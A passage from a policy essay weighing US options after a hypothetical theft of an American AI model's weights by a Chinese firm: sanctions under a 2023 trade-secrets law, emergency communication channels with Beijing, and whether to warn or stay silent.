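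Sanctions could reach the firm itself. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US law from January 2023, requires the president to penalize foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. The president can waive the penalties. If penalized, the firm could lose its foreign customers and suppliers, but it would still have the model. A Lawfare piece on distillation questions whether Washington has enough leverage to change China's AI industry, and whether the Trump administration would damage relations with Beijing to try. The doubt about leverage applies to stolen weights too, though an outright theft might make Washington more willing to act.

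Governments could also warn each other before anyone enters a network. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the United States and other countries agree on red lines and set up channels for communicating about AI emergencies. In the hypothetical case, Washington could tell Beijing that an American company had lost a model, that the evidence pointed to a particular firm, and that it wanted Chinese police to secure the servers. If the Americans later entered the network anyway, Chinese officials would at least know what the Americans had said they were looking for.

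In the first minutes of the transfer, it would make sense to stay silent and call the hosting company, because a warning would give the thief time to hide the file. By Saturday morning, secrecy would do little to help recover the model, because the firm has had hours to make copies that take 80 seconds each. A warning might still fail if Beijing had ordered the theft or did not believe the message, but secrecy would make any American intrusion look more like an attack.
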